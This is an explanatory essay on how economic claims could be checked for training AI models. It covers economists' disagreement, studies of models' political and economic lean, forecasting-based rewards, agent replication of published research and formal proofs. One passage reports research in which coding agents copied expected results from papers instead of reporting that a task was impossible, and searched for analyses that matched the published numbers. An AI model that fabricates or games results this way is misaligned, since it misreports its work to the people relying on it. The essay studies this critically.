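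That figure comes from only 24 economics papers, so its margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues report a much higher rate, 87 per cent, when their researchers added new data, such as a later round of the same survey. The two projects chose different papers and different kinds of new data, so neither figure gives a general replication rate for economics. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* also points out that nobody can call a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable.

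Even a clear failure to replicate may not settle a dispute. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama. Researchers who repeat it today must choose between Obama and the current president. If their result differs, the two sides can still argue about whether the original was wrong, the new study was badly designed, or people have changed.

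### Forecasts and the wait for an answer

Researchers can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but a model trained this year can't learn from growth figures for 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) show how much economists can disagree in the meantime. They surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the economists earned $100 an hour.

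The researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Each economist estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast economic growth under it. This let the researchers separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how a given amount of improvement will affect the economy.

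They first combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution, then divided its variance into four parts. For annual growth in the years to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
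| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

The economists disagreed far more about AI's economic effects than about how quickly it will improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people mainly disagree about the pace of improvement. The economists' own uncertainty was larger than either kind of disagreement, so most of them would not have been very surprised if a colleague's forecast had turned out to be right.

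The economists disagreed about the pace of AI progress, even though this disagreement explains only a tiny share of the differences in their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But if two economists at 6.7 and 20 per cent both expect rapid progress to add one percentage point to annual growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points as a result. The economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress differed much more, with a quarter at 2.9 per cent or below and another quarter at 4.5 per cent or above.

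The result therefore depends on these economists expecting AI to have fairly modest effects. If both expected rapid progress to add 25 points to growth, the same difference in probabilities would separate their forecasts by more than 3 points. No group in the survey had a median forecast close to that, but some technologists expect far larger effects than these economists do.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics. The economists' written explanations suggest that this was not a large problem, since they most often cited factors such as slow adoption, an ageing population and past growth rates.

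Waiting until 2030 will test only some of these forecasts. At most one of the three scenarios will match what happens, so the forecasts for the other two can never be checked. If progress is moderate, economists who disagreed about the effects of rapid progress will learn little about who was right. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether the economists' average forecast, a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, was accurate, because it takes many such forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

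### What a panel of economists agrees on

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of senior economists, nearly all at leading American universities. Members respond to a short statement on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. They also rate their confidence and can add a comment. The centre publishes each member's vote by name, along with the totals with and without weighting by confidence.

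Weighting votes by confidence can change the result. If three members agree with a confidence of 3 out of 10 and one disagrees with a confidence of 9, the unweighted count is three to one, but the weighted count is a tie. The weights reflect how sure the members are, which may have little to do with how often they are right.

In 2023, economists disagreed about whether using AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth in income per person over the two decades after that. Daron Acemoglu wrote that there was no evidence that companies could use large language models effectively in production. Eric Maskin thought AI would most likely raise growth very substantially eventually, but perhaps not within ten years. Caroline Hoxby was "confident that this is uncertain" because she had not seen a convincing analysis. These comments predate most of today's AI systems, but they show that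 experts can disagree about the evidence, the timing, and whether anyone yet knows enough to answer.

The wording creates some disagreement too. Two economists who both expect growth to rise by half a percentage point may vote differently because only one of them considers that "substantial". The votes alone don't show whether people disagree about the economy or about what "substantial" means.

The panel has also split over the minimum wage. In 2013, about a third of members agreed that raising the federal minimum to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third disagreed, and about a quarter were uncertain. Yet nearly half agreed that the benefits to workers who kept or found jobs made the rise desirable despite its costs, and only about one in ten disagreed. Some members must have supported the rise even though they thought it might reduce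 employment. Whether higher pay for many workers justifies lost jobs for a few is partly a value judgement, which better employment data can't settle.

Karger and colleagues found a similar gap between forecasts and policy preferences. Of the six policies in their survey, the economists expected a federal job guarantee to do the most to keep people in the workforce, but only 13.7 per cent supported it, compared with 57.1 per cent of the public. More generous unemployment insurance had the support of 62.3 per cent of the economists, although their median forecast was no change in growth or the size of the workforce. Values probably explain only part of this gap, because economists may also have considered costs and side effects that the survey's forecasts didn't cover. But a model can't predict economists' recommendations from the growth and employment effects they expect alone.

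Some economists would reply that this exaggerates the disagreement, since the profession agrees on a great deal. In 2012, about four in five of the panel's members disagreed that limits on rent increases in cities such as New York had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing, and only 2 per cent agreed. In 2018, no member agreed that new tariffs on steel and aluminium would improve Americans' welfare. An answer that presented economists as evenly divided on either question would be misleading.

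This reply is right about many questions, and a laboratory could reasonably use such votes to check whether a model describes expert opinion accurately. Researchers have also begun comparing models' own answers with the panel's. But economists can agree that a policy is harmful without agreeing on the details. The vote against tariffs doesn't show how many jobs they would save in steel mills or destroy in car factories. Karger and colleagues note that most panel members agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size. Even a nearly unanimous vote doesn't test whether a claim is true, since panel members, like forum voters, may share a mistake.

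### Courts, archives and arguments

Lawyers disagree as much as economists do, but a court can decide a case even when neither side persuades the other. A validator can then look up the ruling and mark an answer wrong if it misreports what the court decided. The court's authority resembles that of a maintainer who decides what goes into a software project, but a court is much slower, and a higher court may reverse its decision. On questions that no court has decided, lawyers can only argue from the wording of the law and from similar cases. A ruling also doesn't settle whether the law is fair.

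Historians rely on archives. A dated letter can show that a minister knew about a plan before it began, and anyone who can read the letter can catch a model that misquotes it. Archives are less conclusive about causes. Historians who have read the same telegrams still disagree about which government was most responsible for the First World War. They face an extreme form of the economist's problem, because July 1914 happened only once and nobody can observe how it would have gone without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

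In ethics, people rely mainly on argument. A philosopher can show that two of someone's beliefs contradict each other, or that a conclusion depends on an assumption they hadn't noticed. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong has to say what they would tell a murderer who asks where their friend is hiding. They may change their mind or accept that they would have to tell the truth, but no document or experiment can show which they should do. Economists who agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not on whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs, have to argue in the same way.

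## How do models answer economic questions on which experts disagree?

A chatbot usually answers whatever a user asks, even a question that an economist could decline to answer as unsettled, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Researchers can therefore ask models and economists the same disputed questions and compare the answers.

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on 885 statements that the Kent Clark Center had put to its American, European and finance panels between 2011 and 2026. They also collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

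In the prompt, the researchers told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain its choice in one or two sentences, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They turned off the randomness in the models' output, so each model gave its most probable answer. They also left optional extended reasoning off, though two of the DeepSeek models always reason at length. They counted an answer as a match if it was the same as the economists' most common vote.

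The best model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched that vote 64.6 per cent of the time. The table compares one leading model from each company with the economists and excludes abstentions.

| | Matched the most common vote | Answered "uncertain" | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 19.9% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 32.9% | 6.5 |
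| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 8.1% | 7.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | 25.6% | 5.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 models matched the most common vote more often than the average panel member did. This doesn't make them better economists, because the majority can be wrong and a panel member who dissents for a good reason counts as a miss. A program with no knowledge of economics that answered "agree" to everything would match about 41 per cent of the economists' individual votes, and probably a larger share of their most common votes.

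The panel's votes are public, so some of them may be in the models' training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about a fifth of a step on the five-step scale for statements published after its training data ended, which suggests that it had relied partly on memorized votes. Claude 3 Haiku's error showed no such rise. Both models are old, and too few statements have been published since the newer models' training data ended to test them the same way.

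Models did slightly worse on recent statements, mainly because economists were more divided about them. Gürdal and Torul estimated that the average error grew by 0.007 steps a year, or about a tenth of a step over the period. When they accounted for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain, the estimate fell by about 74 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Some of that results from how the study scores answers. If 40 per cent of economists agree with a statement, 35 per cent are uncertain and 25 per cent disagree, a model that answers "uncertain" gets no credit, although its answer describes the state of the profession at least as well as "agree" does. Economists also match each other less often on contested statements. Two economists picked at random gave the same answer 31 per cent of the time on the most contested third of the statements, compared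 with 47 per cent on the least contested third.

Two models gave the same answer far more often than two economists did, agreeing 61 per cent of the time on the most contested statements. Someone who asks five chatbots about the minimum wage will therefore hear less disagreement than someone who asks five economists.

### Agreement without conviction

The models almost never chose "strongly agree". Gürdal and Torul compare the models' answers with economists' responses that include abstentions, but the models had no option to abstain. The third column of the table recalculates the economists' shares, counting only those who voted.

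| Response | Economists, including abstentions | Economists who voted | Average of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Abstained | 17.9% | – | – |

With abstentions included, the models appear to choose "agree" almost twice as often as economists. If abstentions are excluded, "agree" and "strongly agree" together make up about 57 per cent of the economists' answers and 60 per cent of the models'. The models therefore agreed about as often as the economists, but hardly ever strongly. They also disagreed more often and were uncertain half as often.

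Gürdal and Torul think the most plausible explanation is that human feedback trained the models to sound neutral. But training for neutrality should discourage strong answers in both directions, and some models strongly disagreed more often than the economists did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 6.3 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 did so 7 per cent.

Turning off randomness may also have reduced the number of strong answers. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 55 per cent and "strongly agree" 45 per cent will then answer "agree" every time. This can't easily explain a figure as low as 0.1 per cent, because "strongly agree" was presumably the economists' most common vote on some statements. A different prompt might also have changed the result, but the researchers used only one.

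Gürdal and Torul also measured conviction in the models' written explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sample justification for each of the five options, and a program measured which sample each explanation most resembled. "Strongly agree" received 22.3 per cent of the total weight, and they conclude that the models' reasoning is more forceful than the answers the models chose.

That conclusion needs better evidence, because the method may be adding noise instead of uncovering hidden opinions. The formula magnifies small differences. A similarity score of 0.81 gives an option 2.7 times as much weight as a score of 0.80. Answers inferred from the explanations matched the economists' most common vote only 28 to 38 per cent of the time, far less often than the models' actual votes did.

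The models' stated confidence averaged 7.5, compared with 5.8 for the economists. It was only slightly higher, by at most 0.57 points, when a model matched the common vote than when it didn't. On statements that divided the economists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most, while Grok 4.1 barely lowered its own.

By one standard measure, 13 of the models were nevertheless better than the economists at judging how likely they were to be right. This measure treats a confidence of 6 as a 60 per cent chance of having chosen the most common vote, but economists use the number to say how sure they are of their own view. The Kent Clark Center records, for example, that Daron Acemoglu voted "uncertain" on whether AI would raise growth, with a confidence of 6.

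Raters tend to reward confident answers, so feedback may have raised the models' stated confidence. It would then also have had to discourage them from agreeing strongly, and the study can't show whether feedback had either effect.

### Towards the market or towards government?

Gürdal and Torul also examined which economists the models tended to match. They classed economists at the University of Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as more favourable to government intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the market-oriented group 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists at other institutions, and the interventionist group 1.9 points more often. The two figures were nearly equal for GPT-5.2.

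They report a statistically significant market-oriented bias in 13 of the 15 models, but that result comes from comparing the market-oriented group with economists in neither group. In a direct comparison of the two groups, only 10 of the 15 models were closer to the market-oriented one. Fifteen coin tosses produce at least ten heads about 15 per cent of the time, and the models are weaker evidence than independent tosses because they so often give the same answers.

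The models leaned the other way when the researchers used their explanations instead of their votes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate Acemoglu and John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist, and picked the 346 statements on which the two imitations clearly disagreed. The explanations of 14 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. This result depends on how one model imitates two economists and on the noisy method for scoring explanations. Neither the votes nor the explanations provide strong enough evidence to establish which way the models lean.

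Published research offers a different standard. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each records whether one thing, such as a rise in the minimum wage, increased or reduced another, such as hiring. Four language models that were not shown the results judged which result a supporter of free markets and a supporter of government intervention would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, or about 10 per cent.

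The researchers then gave 20 models the background to each finding and asked them to predict its direction. Closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Google, were right 72.5 per cent of the time when the finding supported the interventionist expectation and 64.1 per cent when it supported the market one. Open models had a wider gap of 14.2 points. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20 points, and almost absent in trade. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist findings, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the market ones.

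Lee and colleagues call this an ideological bias, but sensible guessing could produce much of it. Among the contested findings that supported one side, 57.7 per cent supported the interventionist expectation. Suppose a model knows the answer half the time, and otherwise guesses "interventionist" 57.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would be

- interventionist findings: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.577 = 79 per cent
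- market findings: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.423 = 71 per cent

This model has no political preference, yet its gap is nearly 8 points, close to that of the closed models. The open models' gap is harder to explain, since they would have to guess more than nine times out of ten. When Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

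Some studies have no economic finding to compare the models' answers with. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) experimentally varied the features of economic policies to see which most affected models' evaluations. The models took economic logic into account but tended to give priority to employment, which Chupilkin interprets as a left-wing lean. How much employment should count is partly a value judgement, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong about economics.

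### Before and after post-training

None of these studies observed how the models were trained. Any lean could come from the initial training text, the raters, the developers' policies or some combination. To separate these causes, researchers can compare a base model, which has had only its initial training, with its post-trained version.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the base and post-trained versions of three open models 46 policy questions from a survey of American voters. They placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base models were mostly near the centre, and post-training moved all three close to the strong Democrats. Qwen 2.5 moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 3 2.9 points and Llama 3.1 1.0 point. The researchers conclude that post-training introduces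 most of the lean or greatly amplifies it.

Base models can be near the centre without having moderate views, though. They continue text instead of answering questions, and these three gave an almost even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as random answering would. Their answers weren't random, because they mostly stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But the lean may have been present and too weak for the survey to detect.

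Evidence from the training data supports that possibility. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of the text used to train a smaller Olmo 3 model, excluding code and mathematics.

| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
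|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later training on selected text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contained less political material than the pre-training data, but that material was more one-sided. Across eight policy issues, positions in the pre-training text correlated at 0.92 with those of the base model, and positions in the fine-tuning examples correlated at 0.96 with those of the fine-tuned model. Post-training may therefore strengthen a lean that the model already has, and make it easier to measure by teaching the model to answer questions.

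Free-market economic policy was an exception. Opposition to it was stronger in the initial training text than in the post-training data, so feedback is less likely to explain the model's lean on economics than its lean on social issues. Ceron and colleagues stress that they found correlations and did not test what would happen if the data changed. They also had data from every training stage for only one family of models.

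Some of the lean in the post-training data may come from the models that wrote the answers if the developers built this data without human raters, as they did for the Think version of Olmo 3.

Other comparisons of base and post-trained models give mixed results. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with 30 versions of each prompt. Post-trained models generally leaned further left than base models, but the measured lean often changed with the prompt. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, exaggerated the lean of some models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports small or moderate effects of post-training on most questions, and a change of direction on a few.

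*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the number of studies finding a left-wing bias shows that the bias exists. This is probably right for many social questions, but the number of studies is weaker evidence if they use the same flawed questionnaire. It is also weak evidence of how models answer any one economic question.

Post-training also makes models more likely to avoid taking sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses politicians' social media posts to test political positions. After post-training, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen. A model can therefore become more neutral on some questions and lean further to one side on others.

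### What reward models add

Reward models offer a more direct way to study the effect of ratings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The results varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on the minimum wage and right-leaning ones on taxation.

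The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using mostly scientific and everyday facts with political content removed. These models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. Differences in writing style did not explain most of this, and the cause remains unknown. But the result shows that a reward model can develop a political lean without learning from anyone's political preferences.

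The base model may be one source. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, but the Llama version scored variants of "freedom" highest, while the Gemma version favored variants of "love".

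Christian and colleagues found similar differences in the base models and in reward models they trained themselves on identical data. These differences concern freedom and love, not economic policy, so they aren't direct evidence about how models answer economic questions. But if the same ratings can produce reward models with different values, researchers can't attribute those values to the raters alone.

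### What developers now ask for

Developers also decide directly how a model should handle political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias and should be objective by default, with the user in control. MediaPost lists three common forms of bias that OpenAI found: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, emphasising one side "where multiple perspectives are warranted", and using emotional language that amplifies the user's slant.

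Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic also trains Claude toward this standard. According to the press report *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, the company uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of chosen traits, including answering in a way that doesn't identify Claude as either conservative or liberal.

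A policy like this could make a model choose "agree" over "strongly agree" even if no rater objected to strong views. Outsiders can't separate the policy's effect from the effect of ratings if a company doesn't release its base models and reward models.

Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model paired requests from opposing political perspectives and having another model compare the answers. Fortune (2025) reports the company's scores as 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Claude models did the grading, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The two judges differed most on Llama 4.

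Treating both sides equally can also misrepresent the evidence. The Kent Clark Center's panel split on the minimum wage, so an answer that argued both sides with equal depth and quality would be accurate. The same approach would be inaccurate on rent limits, because hardly any panel members thought such limits had improved affordable housing.

OpenAI's phrase about perspectives that are "warranted" allows for this difference, but someone still has to decide which questions deserve equal treatment. In Lee and colleagues' data, market and interventionist economists would have expected different results for only about a tenth of the findings, which suggests that many questions don't. A developer could require equal respect for people's values while letting the evidence determine how much weight each factual claim receives. That would work well for rent limits, but for the minimum wage the developer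 would have to judge evidence that economists dispute.

Users could instead judge whether a model's answers are biased. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Companies could use users' ratings to find language that needlessly alienates people. But users may see an accurate answer as biased if it contradicts their beliefs, and training on their ratings would then penalise that answer.

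In July 2025 President Trump signed an order directing U.S. federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. According to Fortune, the companies that must deal with the new rules include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may prefer to train one compliant model for all its customers rather than maintain a separate version for the government.

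It can be hard for a model to be both truthful and neutral when the government takes a side. A model that reports the panel's lack of support for the Trump administration's 2018 steel tariffs describes expert opinion accurately, but an official who supports tariffs might consider the answer partisan.

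## Where could checks for economics come from?

An answer about the minimum wage may satisfy users and officials with its neutral tone and still be wrong. To train a model to be right, a developer needs a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Researchers have looked for such scores in the outcomes of events, in published data and code, in formal proofs and in simulated economies. They have also tested whether training on mathematics improves a model in other subjects. If it does, a separate check for economics would be less necessary.

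### Forecasts with known outcomes

Anyone can mark a forecast once the outcome is in. The usual mark for a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

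Forecasters do best under this score by giving their honest probability. Suppose the evidence points to a 70 per cent chance of a recession. A forecaster who answers 70 per cent has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 90 per cent raises the expected loss to 0.25, and answering 100 per cent raises it to 0.30. Raters tend to prefer confident answers, but this score penalises confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

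Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative of the Brier score as the reward for an open model with 14 billion weights. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and compared its forecast with the outcome. For a second version they added 100,000 questions that a program had written. They trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes instead of how to forecast.

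The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the share of events that happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts per question | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's betting price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

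The trained model beat o1, which is probably at least ten times larger. A version trained on only the 10,000 betting questions scored 0.199, so most of the lead came from the extra questions or from combining forecasts. People betting their own money were still far more accurate than any of the models.

The way a developer turns the score into an advantage can undo the incentive to be honest. Olmo 3's developers only subtracted the group's average reward, but the standard version of their method also divides the result by the standard deviation, so that every group has the same spread. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance, and half of the model's attempts answer 10 per cent and half answer 0 per cent. The table shows the advantage of answering 0 per cent.

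| Method | Event doesn't happen (9 times in 10) | Event happens (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

With division, a rare, large loss counts no more than a small gain, so the model learns to rule out things that are merely unlikely. When Turtel and colleagues used division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9 per cent when they didn't. The overconfident version gave a zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

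Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training models on old questions and hiding the later news. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, paired 1,568 past Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can research an event as if it were still in the future and then revise its forecast at later dates. All 12 models they tested had better Brier scores when they could use the research tools. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes training a model on live events for eight days in a row and reports that its forecasts improved.

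Questions can also be written and graded without human work. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how one language model turned 250,000 news articles into about 50,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine on a certain date, while another removed wording that gave away the answer.

Recent results are less impressive than their headline claims. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a trained model with web search beat every leading model in the comparison. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better), and a gap that small could easily be luck. If the paper uses the usual scale, both models did slightly worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to everything, although the questions may have been unusually hard. Training did improve calibration by 30 to 40 per cent, and the model needed 2.25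 searches per attempt instead of 3.8.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) is the closest of these studies to economics. It describes a model with 30 billion weights that learned to forecast the returns of 500 stocks from past prices and news, and did better than the leading models in the test. Before this training, models typically predicted movements only 14 to 44 per cent as large as the real ones. Some of this shortfall is sensible, although the paper treats it as a weakness. Much of a stock's movement is unpredictable, so a good forecast should usually be smaller than the actual movement.

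The longest forecasts in that study were for 126 trading days ahead, or about six months. Many arguments in economics concern effects that take years to appear, and developers can use old questions about those effects only if the model's training text doesn't contain the outcome.

Accurate forecasts also don't show that a model understands causes. Suppose a city raises its minimum wage, and two economists forecast whether its restaurants will employ fewer people a year later. One thinks the rise will eliminate 20 jobs while the local economy otherwise holds steady. The other thinks the rise will have no effect, but that a weakening economy will eliminate 20 jobs. Both put the probability of a fall at 70 per cent. If employment falls, both score 0.09, and training on that score would reinforce either explanation equally in a model that gave it. But only the first explanation implies that cancelling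 the rise would have saved the jobs.

More questions could help to separate the two. If the local economy is weakening, shops and offices should lose jobs too, and so should restaurants in the next town. A model with the wrong theory would be less likely to get all of these forecasts right. But it could still do well by learning which things tend to happen together, even when one doesn't cause the other. A falling barometer, for example, helps to predict a storm, but adjusting the barometer would not stop it.

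### Rerunning published research

Many economists publish the data and code behind their results. A program can rerun the code and compare the new number with the published one, much as Olmo's developers compared answers in mathematics. Researchers can reproduce most published results from leading journals this way, but the work is slow and expensive, so several groups have tested whether AI can do it.

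Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 288 researchers worked in 103 small teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal oversight. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a paper in economics, political science or psychology, look for coding errors, and carry out up to two robustness checks. The organisers had already found errors in some of the papers and kept those errors secret, so they had something like an answer key.

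Teams without AI reproduced the results 94 per cent of the time, AI-assisted teams 91 per cent and AI-led teams 37 per cent. AI assistance had no measurable benefit, and the assisted teams found significantly fewer major coding errors than the teams without AI. The AI-led teams were also 25 percentage points behind in proposing good robustness checks and 33 points behind in carrying them out, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted, and AI-led teams on assessing research reproducibility*.

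The trial used ChatGPT as it was in 2024, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call the 37 per cent a lower bound. Coding agents have since become much better at this. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right and Codex 62.1 per cent. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems by itself.

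These figures don't show how well agents would handle economics papers, because the set contained none. The researchers also left out results that came out differently when they ran the code by hand, so the tasks were cleaner than a random sample of published work. On *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a harder test that includes many economics papers, Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best earlier result was 36.6 per cent.

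One of their experiments shows how this check could fail as a training reward. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report that. Both agents did this every time when they were given only the available data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code did it 63.3 per cent of the time and Codex 90 per cent, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper instead. Rewarding a match with the published number would reward this copying, so a developer would have to hide the paper's results from the agent.

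Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the prompt could lead the agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result instead of faithfully running the code.

Even a match obtained honestly shows only that the code produces the number. If a published paper on school-leaving laws had kept the probable misprint in Ohio's leaving age, the check would give full reward to an agent that repeated it and possibly none to one that corrected it. Nor could the check distinguish between the three economists who chose different comparison cities, since each could supply code that reproduces their own estimate.

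*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which agents have to rebuild a result from a paper's description of its methods, without the original code. This can expose choices that the description leaves out. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) gives examples, including how to treat missing values, whom to leave out of the sample and how to transform a variable. Economists can debate these choices once they know about them, but a matching number doesn't show that the choices were sensible.

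Developers could instead reward agents for finding known errors, like the ones in the 2024 trial. That would teach a useful skill without rewarding agents for agreeing with the paper. It would work for wrongly merged datasets and for code that doesn't match the described method, because economists agree that these are mistakes. A judge would again have to assess the choice of comparison city.

### Proofs that a program can check

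Proofs in economic theory can be checked more strictly, using a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a model writes out the definitions, the assumptions and every step of a proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. This pass-or-fail result can serve as a verifiable reward. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way on about 80 million mathematical statements. Together with a system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

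Some economic theorems already have proofs that a computer can check. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, a foundation of the theory of choice under risk. Roughly, the theorem shows that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, they act as if they are maximising the average value of some measure of satisfaction. Other researchers have formalised results about games, voting, auctions and similar mechanisms. But a model can't easily build on results scattered across separate projects. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an attempt to collect definitions and theorems from the computational side of economics in one shared library, with AI doing some of the laborious work of translating them into formal language.

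Economists still write most of their theory in ordinary mathematics, which Lean can't read. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, compares ways of checking such work when a language model writes it. The toolbox doesn't provide machine-checked proofs, and Koren warns readers that its mathematics is unverified. It relies on other kinds of scrutiny, and Koren tried three versions on one problem, which was to design incentives that discourage inflated university grades:

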